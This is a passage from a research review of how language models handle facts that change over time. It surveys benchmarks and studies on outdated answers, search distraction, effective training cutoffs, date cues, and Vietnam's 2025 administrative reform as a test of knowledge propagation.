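For this model, the direction depends on the data, not the measure, probably because of how DynamicQA identifies changeable facts. It uses the same relations for both classes and counts a fact as temporal if Wikidata's editors have changed it more than once. Dey and colleagues point out that 1,369 of its 2,495 temporal facts have an edit count of two, only one more than the static facts. Many concern things that can't change, such as who directed a film. Since most Wikidata edits are corrections or late additions, results on DynamicQA probably apply more to facts that editors revise than to facts that change.

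MuLan's data are better suited to the question, but its finding doesn't hold for every model. Dey and colleagues ran MuLan's test on three sizes of Gemma 3. Changeable facts were easier to update, by 10 points, in the model with four billion weights, but there was almost no difference in the models with one billion and twelve billion. In WikiRecentChanges, six of the eight models followed false passages slightly more often for stable facts than for changed ones. Dey and colleagues consider the question open, and there is little support for a general rule in either direction.

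### When stored text contains the old answer

A search may return the old fact along with the new one. *EvoWiki* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compared snapshots of Wikidata and Wikipedia from September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024, and sorted facts about people into stable, changed and entirely new. The stable group includes facts about athletes who happened to stay with one team, so Wallat and colleagues couldn't use it to test whether models recognise permanent facts. *EvoWiki* also counts outdated answers, and the table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on changed facts.

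| What the prompt contains | Direct questions: new answer | Direct questions: new or old answer | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 7.0% | 24.6% | 14.0% |
| Results of a search | 49.0% | 72.7% | 17.9% |
| The relevant sentences from Wikipedia | 75.2% | 83.5% | 60.3% |

Tang and colleagues don't explain how they counted old answers, but the numbers only make sense if the middle column accepts either the old or the new answer. On that reading, the search made right answers seven times as common, but outdated answers also rose from about 18% to 24%, probably because a Wikipedia article about a footballer also names all the player's former clubs. The search hardly helped with multi-hop questions. The result was similar on WikiBigEdit, where the search usually failed to find both facts.

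Training can make prompting more effective. After training on question-answer pairs, Llama gave the new answer 80.8% of the time when the prompt included the right sentence, up from 75.2%. Training on the articles alone lowered the figure to 71.0%.

A new document can also make stored text false without mentioning it. A report that Queen Elizabeth II has died makes an older entry naming her as Scotland's head of state wrong, even if the report never mentions Scotland. Ordinary retrieval would keep both texts and might return the old one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, designed a system called ERASE that revises the store whenever a document arrives. It keeps short statements of fact, each with a record of when it was known to be true or false, and works in four steps:

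1. A search finds the stored facts most similar to the new document.
2. A language model decides whether the document supports each fact, contradicts it or doesn't affect it.
3. The model marks each contradicted fact as false from that date or, if it can, rewrites it as a true one, so that King Charles III becomes Scotland's head of state.
4. The model extracts new facts from the document and adds them to the store.

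Li and colleagues tested ERASE on 1,149 news articles in date order and on made-up conversations between people whose lives change. ERASE was more accurate than ordinary retrieval, by 7 to 13 percentage points with Mixtral 8x7B and 6 to 10 with Llama 3 8B. Some of this gain came from storing short facts instead of whole passages. In conversations where a fact had changed once, Llama scored 57.8% with stored passages, 62.6% with stored facts and 65.3% with ERASE.

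Those figures leave out a harder set of conversations, in which the speakers don't mention every consequence of a change. For example, if Bob says he has left Microsoft for Google, the store should also stop listing Jane, who works at Microsoft, as his colleague. After one such change, Llama scored 26.5% with ERASE and 26.4% with the same kind of store left unrevised. The search often missed the entries that needed changing, and the models struggled to infer the consequences. Even with the whole conversation in its prompt, Mixtral reached only 43.2%. So even when facts are stored as text, a change may not reach related answers.

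Revising the store also takes many tokens. In the conversation tests with Mixtral, ERASE used about 42,000 tokens to add a document, as many as it used to answer 25 questions, so it makes sense only where questions far outnumber new documents.

### Search results that mislead

Stronger models with live web search still make many mistakes about recent facts. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested 13 models on 144 difficult questions. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 26.4% to 49.3%.

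To find out why a model failed, the researchers asked it again with only the pages that contained the answer. If it then succeeded, they put the other search results back and asked once more. A model that failed at this step had been distracted by the other results, since it could answer from the right pages alone. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two best models, distraction was a bigger problem than failing to find the right page.

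In a controlled version, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini a fixed set of pages. It scored 70.8% with only the right pages and 64.6% when they added outdated ones. Adding recent pages about a slightly different question lowered the score to 55.6%. For instance, a page naming Taylor Swift as the artist with the most Album of the Year awards could mislead a model asked who has won the most, because sound engineers also receive the award. Invented claims and old pages with new dates lowered the score to 43.1%, and hiding the web addresses as well lowered it to 34.0%.

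The models relied heavily on dates and web addresses to choose between pages. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages, without changing their text, lowered scores by 7.3 points, and swapping the addresses of correct and fake pages lowered them by 23.6.

### Looking for a change that nobody mentions

Unlike Hu and colleagues' questions, the indirect requests in *BlindToChange* don't state what the model has to find. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died in March 2026. The direct question is whether he is alive, and the matching indirect request is for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a book on programming languages. This is a dependent question because Hoare would have been a good suggestion before his death.

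A model may omit Hoare without having used the new fact. The test therefore includes a request only if the model recommended the person in all three of its answers with search off. The model passes if it no longer recommends the person with search on. The table shows six models using their own companies' search tools at a high reasoning setting.

| Model | Deaths: direct | Deaths: indirect | Ends of terms of office: direct | Ends of terms of office: indirect |
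|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 92.0% | 98.5% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100% | 72.5% | 99.0% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 69.0% | 96.0% | 85.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5% | 64.5% | 91.0% | 74.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0% | 34.5% | 89.6% | 72.2% |

Most of these models could find a death almost every time they were asked about it, yet they often recommended people who had died. The median gap for deaths was 40.5 points at the low setting and 27.5 at the high one.

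*BlindToChange* also ran the models with a common search tool that records every query, and instructed them to search before answering anything that might depend on recent events. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and setting, at least 75% of the failures on deaths involved no search that could have revealed the death. At the low setting, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 68% of these requests without searching at all. When it searched at least twice, it was right 79% of the time. More reasoning helped almost entirely by prompting more of these searches. Newer models may therefore do better simply by searching more often.

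The gap was usually smaller for terms of office, probably because officeholders change so often that models are more likely to check. What a model has learned about which facts change therefore seems to affect when it searches, even though it had little effect on which passages the models in WikiRecentChanges relied on. But it helps little with deaths, which happen only once to each person and rule out any future role.

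An instruction to verify everything would help, but the model would first have to identify what its answer assumes, and a list of suggested authors can assume that they are alive without stating it. Some changes lie outside the answer's assumptions. *BlindToChange* gives the example of a drought that has driven the animals away from a wildlife reserve. A model asked where to go on safari could confirm that the reserve is open and still recommend it, because nothing in the request or the answer suggests searching for a drought. A model that had learned about the drought in training would have a reason to check.

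## Models that hold both the old fact and the new one

When a developer trains a new model on more recent text, nobody has to list the changes or write edits, because the text already includes reports of events such as a drought or an election. But it also includes what people wrote before the change, and there is usually far more of that older text. The model may be able to produce both the old answer and the new one, and which one it gives can depend on how someone asks.

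### Effective cutoffs

A stated cutoff indicates roughly when the developer stopped collecting text, but not which period most of that text describes. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, define a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that the model matches best. To measure it for Wikipedia, they collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most heavily edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average perplexity.

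GPT-J and other models trained on the Pile best matched Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia snapshot in that collection. This is ten months before the first WikiFactDiff snapshot, so GPT-J may never have learned some of that dataset's "old" facts. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023, but the model best matched versions from mid-2019.

Cheng and colleagues searched RedPajama's training data for copies of the articles and found that over 80% were versions from before 2023. Many came from web crawls, which pick up old copies of Wikipedia text on other sites, so a 2023 crawl can contain versions from as early as 2016. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their programs miss copies with small differences, so an old version may appear many times and the official snapshot only once. The Pile's makers had deliberately included their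 Wikipedia snapshot three times. Cheng and colleagues found that models trained on a version of the Pile without the extra copies had an earlier effective cutoff.

Newer models' stated cutoffs can also differ from where their knowledge appears to end. Pęzik and colleagues list OpenAI's stated cutoff for GPT-OSS-120B as July 2024, but the model's scores on news questions dropped after September 2023. When asked for its cutoff, the model gave September 2021. Stated dates can also be too early. *FinCutBench*, by Li and colleagues, found that GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy kept falling until June 2026, though its stated cutoff is 16 February 2026. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may have information about events from a few months after its stated cutoff, because developers don't guarantee that date.

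Different tests can also give different dates for the same model. *FinCutBench* puts the end of Claude Haiku 4.5's decline in accuracy at February 2025, while *HindsightBench* (2026), which uses dated decision tasks, puts the model's cutoff at October 2024. The date can also vary by subject. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy was lowest in March 2026 for market movements, in June for industry news and in August for economic policy.

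A model's answers may therefore come from different years. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asked versions of OLMo 2, which has a cutoff of about 2023, for 18 facts that change regularly, using three wordings for each. Some answers were correct for 2023, and others had been correct in earlier years. A model that gave an older answer may never have learned the newer fact, or may have learned it but not used it.

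### When the former office-holder wins

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*. They collected 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They kept a change only if one term ended as the next began and the earlier holder had served long enough to appear in training text.

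They asked each question with and without a date, as in "Who is the head coach of this team?" and "As of 2023, who was the head coach of this team?" Each answer's score is its average log-probability per token:

s(answer, question) = (1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | the question and the answer's earlier tokens),

where n is the number of tokens in the answer. A change passes the filter for missing knowledge if the newer name scores at least −3 after the dated question, which means a typical probability of about 5% per token. Hossain and colleagues call a case a "parametric temporal conflict" if the older name scores higher without the date and the newer name scores higher with it.

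Before any filtering, each of the four models tested, none of which had chat training, gave the older name a higher score in 53% or 54% of cases. The smallest model passed the filter for only 28% of the changes and Llama 3.1 8B for 66%, so much of the apparent preference for older names may have been due to missing knowledge. The table shows the conflicts that remained after filtering and how often three interventions gave the newer name the higher score.

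| Model | Conflicts, as a share of changes that passed the filter | Number of conflicts | Fixed by a date before the question | Fixed by asking for the most up-to-date fact | Fixed by copying an internal vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.1% | 101 | 61% | 42% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.1% | 248 | 78% | 28% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.5% | 481 | 79% | 15% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3% | 596 | 81% | 19% | 82% |

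By definition, every conflict is a case where a dated question had already put the newer name ahead. The date's 61% to 81% success rate therefore mainly shows that the effect usually survives a small change of wording, from "As of 2023" to "In 2023".

For the last column, Hossain and colleagues ran the model on the question with and without a date. In a single layer, they copied the vector at the last token of the dated question into the same place in the undated run. The best layers were all in the upper part of the network, and in Llama the best was the last layer. By that point the vector holds most of the model's prediction for the next token, so copying it comes close to copying the answer. The experiment doesn't identify where the model chooses between the old fact and the new one, only where the choice becomes visible.

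They also averaged the change that a date causes in the vector and added that average to the vector in runs without a date. This fixed 29% to 62% of conflicts, while adding a random vector of the same length fixed 18% to 31%. The difference between the two methods was large for the two Qwen models and small for the other two.

Of the 1,287 changes that caused a conflict in at least one model, only six caused one in all four models. A program built to detect conflicts from a model's internal vectors did little better than chance, so an engineer couldn't easily find the questions that need a date.

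The method compares only two names, so it can't detect when a model would have named someone else. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) treats recalling a former office-holder and inventing one as separate errors. When Hossain and colleagues let their models write freely, the models often didn't name anyone, and no intervention reliably produced the newer name.

### Multiple-choice and free answers

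Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Facts Change: Probing LLMs on Evolving Knowledge with evolveQA*, tested answers that chat models write themselves. They created as many as 922 questions from dated announcements about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and from the World Health Organization's disease outbreak reports. One question asks how much data a storage device can transfer by a certain method. The right answer is the latest one published before the model's stated cutoff.

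The 12 models answered 12% to 51% of these questions correctly in their own words, but 53% to 76% when choosing from a list. When their own answer was outdated, they still picked the current one from the list 45% of the time for Amazon, 41% for Microsoft and 32% for disease outbreaks. Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the models have the newer facts but often fail to recall them.

The difference between the two formats is weak evidence for this, because it was sometimes just as large for facts that hadn't changed. On Amazon's services, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose by 36 percentage points when it could choose from a list, for both changed and unchanged facts. Some of the correct choices that followed outdated answers were presumably lucky guesses. In other cases, the model may have lacked the newer fact because its effective cutoff was earlier than the stated one.

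Between 23% and 54% of the free-form answers were outdated, and outdated answers were more common than completely wrong ones. Adding the current date to the prompt generally didn't help.

### A reform that changed thousands of addresses

*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) is the closest test of propagation without editing. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam cut its 63 provinces to 34, abolished its 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards, rural communes and other units at the same level with 3,321. Official tables list every change, so answers can be checked against them. Studies of event-level editing imitate such events with templates, but here the models learned about a real one from their ordinary training text.

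Phan and Nguyen made 7,995 test items from the tables, plus smaller sets of questions for comparing wordings. The main types of question are:

| What the question tests | Example | Answer before the reform | Answer after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A province's successor | Which province-level unit is the area of Bình Dương province in? | Bình Dương | Ho Chi Minh City |
| An old ward's province | Which province is Hòa Hiệp commune, Xuyên Mộc district, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu in? | Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu | Ho Chi Minh City |
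| An old ward's successor | Which ward covers the area of Lạc An commune in Bắc Tân Uyên district, Bình Dương? | Lạc An | Thường Tân |

The first is a direct question about the merger. The second is a dependent question, because anyone who knows that Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu joined Ho Chi Minh City can work out where its wards are now. The third asks for a separate fact.

Twenty-nine of the old provinces became part of a province with a different name. The other 34 names survived, either because the province did not merge or because the merged province took its name. Questions about those 34 serve as controls. A model that has learned only that provinces merged might assign every ward to a neighbouring province and so get the controls wrong.

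On the full set of items, seven small models that were unaware of the reform answered 73% to 91% correctly when neither the ward nor its province had changed, but at most 1% when both had. A general inability to handle the questions therefore doesn't explain their failures on changed units, although many of the unchanged items can be answered by repeating a name in the question.

### The cue ladder

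To separate ignorance of the reform from failure to use it, Phan and Nguyen asked each question in three ways, which they call a cue ladder:

1. with no cue;
2. with a date after the reform, in the form "As of (month and year)";
3. with the reform itself, as "After the 2025 reorganisation of administrative units".

A model counted as knowing the reform if it gave only the new province for at least half of 80 old wards when the question mentioned the reform. Of 67 models, 20 passed, including only one of the 26 run on the researchers' own machines. The true number may be higher, because two more models met this threshold but were left out for returning too many empty answers.

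When the question gave no cue, 14 of the 20 models gave only the new province for at most 11% of the wards. The best results were 55% for Muse-Glimmer-30B, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. When the question included a date, six models reached 100%, and when it named the reform, eight did. This is the outdated default, in which a model answers a plain question with the old fact although it can produce the new one.

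Naming the reform can also overstate what a model knows, because it reveals that units merged and the model might then guess a plausible neighbour. MiniMax-M3, which failed the knowledge test, rose from 0% to 43% when the reform was named. A date doesn't reveal a merger, and giving one raised MiniMax-M3 and two other models that failed the test to no more than 8%. The gain from a date is therefore better evidence of stored knowledge, though it may understate what weaker models know, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 20% with a date and 78% with the reform named.

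On the control questions, neither cue changed answers by more than 3 percentage points for GPT-6 or for most of the Claude models that knew about the reform. But both cues made Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 assign about a fifth of the unaffected wards to a neighbouring province. This resembles bleedover, although nobody had edited either model.

The strict score also makes some models look more outdated than they are. With no cue, Claude Fable 5.1 gave only the new province for 2% of wards, but it mentioned the new province in 86% of its answers. It usually gave the old province first and then explained the change, which is more useful than giving the old name alone. Outside the Claude family, very few answers named both provinces, so a reader given the old one would have no sign that it was out of date.

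*EvolvingQA* had already compared outdated and updated answers after further training, but that test couldn't show whether the model had stored the update, which the cue ladder can. Most of these 20 models had stored the update but gave the outdated answer by default, so a test with only plain questions would have wrongly suggested that they didn't know it.

### Where the date appears

Many chat services put today's date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. Phan and Nguyen asked models about 80 old wards, naming the ward and district but not the province. Even with today's date in the system prompt, ten of 12 models with reasoning switched off still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the wards. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 5.5, at 19%, and Claude Opus 4.7, at 31%.

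Putting "As of" and the date in the question worked better for all eight models that Phan and Nguyen compared directly, though HY4's improvement was too small to be certain. For GPT-6, the share of answers with only the old province fell by 74 percentage points. The share was still between 10% and 86% for every model except Claude Sonnet 5.5. When models could reason first, the date in the question eliminated answers with only the old province for seven of the eight, but the date in the system prompt still left 70% to 78% of them for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3.

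The dates were also worded differently, with "Today is" in the system prompt and "As of" in the question. To check whether this explained the result, Phan and Nguyen swapped the two phrases. "Today is" helped six of the eight models when it was in the question, while "As of" helped only three when it was in the system prompt, so position matters as well as wording. Phan and Nguyen suggest that models may treat a date in the system prompt as the current day, and a date in the question as the period the question is about.

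A tool for looking up the date didn't solve the problem either. With reasoning off, five of six models never used it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, used it for 29% of questions but still gave the old province on all of them. Muse-Glimmer's relatively good score with no cue depended on a date that its software adds automatically. Without that date, its accuracy fell from 55% to 9%.

These comparisons were not part of the original plan, and most are single runs on 80 wards from 24 provinces. Repeated runs varied by up to 10 points, and adding "You are a helpful assistant" as a system prompt shifted one result by as much as 45 points. The broad pattern is convincing because it recurs in models from different companies, but the scores for individual models are rough.

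Adding a date to a question is also an imprecise way to select a fact. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 2,003 facts that had been true for a limited period, such as Barack Obama's presidency. It measured whether a model gives the answer a higher probability when the question has a date from the right period than when it has a wrong date. The five best models did so in 72% to 83% of comparisons. Gemma 2 27B got every comparison right for 6% of the facts, the highest share of any model. That standard is harsh, since each fact involved hundreds of comparisons on average, but some mistakes were basic.

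Training a model to use the current date may be harder than teaching it the facts. In *Engram Injection*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) stored changing facts in weights added to Qwen2.5 3B and gave the model the time as a separate input. They tested it on 62 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair asked before an update and the other after it. Neither version of their method got both questions right for any pair. The same model got 59 pairs right with the full dated history in its prompt, and all 62 when a search supplied four dated records.

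### Does an old address call for an old answer?

An old address includes a district that no longer exists. Someone who asks which province the district belongs to may mean the province at the time, so the old answer is arguably correct. If the models interpret the question this way, their plain answers don't show that they failed to use the update.

Phan and Nguyen tested this by asking about wards under their new names, with no district. Of these names, 120 had also existed before the reform. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave only the old province for 82% of them, Claude Haiku 5.5 for 49%, and Muse-Glimmer without its automatic date for 57%. The questions contained no old address that could have prompted those answers, though a name shared with an old ward may have contributed.

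Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, gave the new province first for 85% to 93% of the new names and the old province alone for at most 1%. When they received an old ward and district without the province, they gave only the old province 85% to 96% of the time. The objection seems right for these two models, since their answers match the period implied by the question. But a user who wants to update an old address would still get the wrong province.

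### Provinces without wards

The models also knew much less about wards than about provinces. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 named the successor of all 29 absorbed provinces with no cue. When told about the reform and asked which new ward had replaced an old one, Opus 5.5 was right 65% of the time, Fable 5.1 46% and GPT-6 40%. The gap was wider for weaker models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer knew the new province for 68% to 84% of the wards but the new ward for at most 4%. Some of these scores are too low because models returned empty answers, up to 45% of the total for Fable 5.1.

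This limited depth is a different problem from the outdated default, because a date or a mention of the reform can't help a model recall a name it never learned. It also isn't evidence of failed inference, because a model can't infer from the merger of Bình Dương with Ho Chi Minh City that Lạc An would become part of Thường Tân. It has to learn that from an official list or a local report, and most wards don't have a Wikipedia article. Phan and Nguyen didn't check which ward changes appeared in the training text, so the missing wards show how little detail the models retained, but not whether the models can work out consequences.

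The province questions test that better. When the question gives only the old ward and district, the model has to recall the old province and then apply the merger. With no cue, 19 of the 20 models gave only the new province for at most 11% of these wards. Mentioning the reform raised every model's score by 24 to 100 percentage points.

Some models could have memorised the new province for each ward, but this is unlikely for the four that had learned hardly any new ward names. Those four probably combined the merger with what they had already learned about the old map. Editing a single fact with ROME or MEMIT rarely produced this result, but the comparison isn't exact, because the models here are much newer and some reasoned before answering.

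GPT-6 shows the remaining difficulty most clearly. With no cue, it could name the province that had absorbed each of the 29 old provinces, but for at least 89% of the old wards, it didn't answer with only the new province. The wording of the province question may have helped, since asking which province Bình Dương province is in hints that it has become part of another. A question about a ward contains no such hint, and GPT-6 seldom applied the merger without one.
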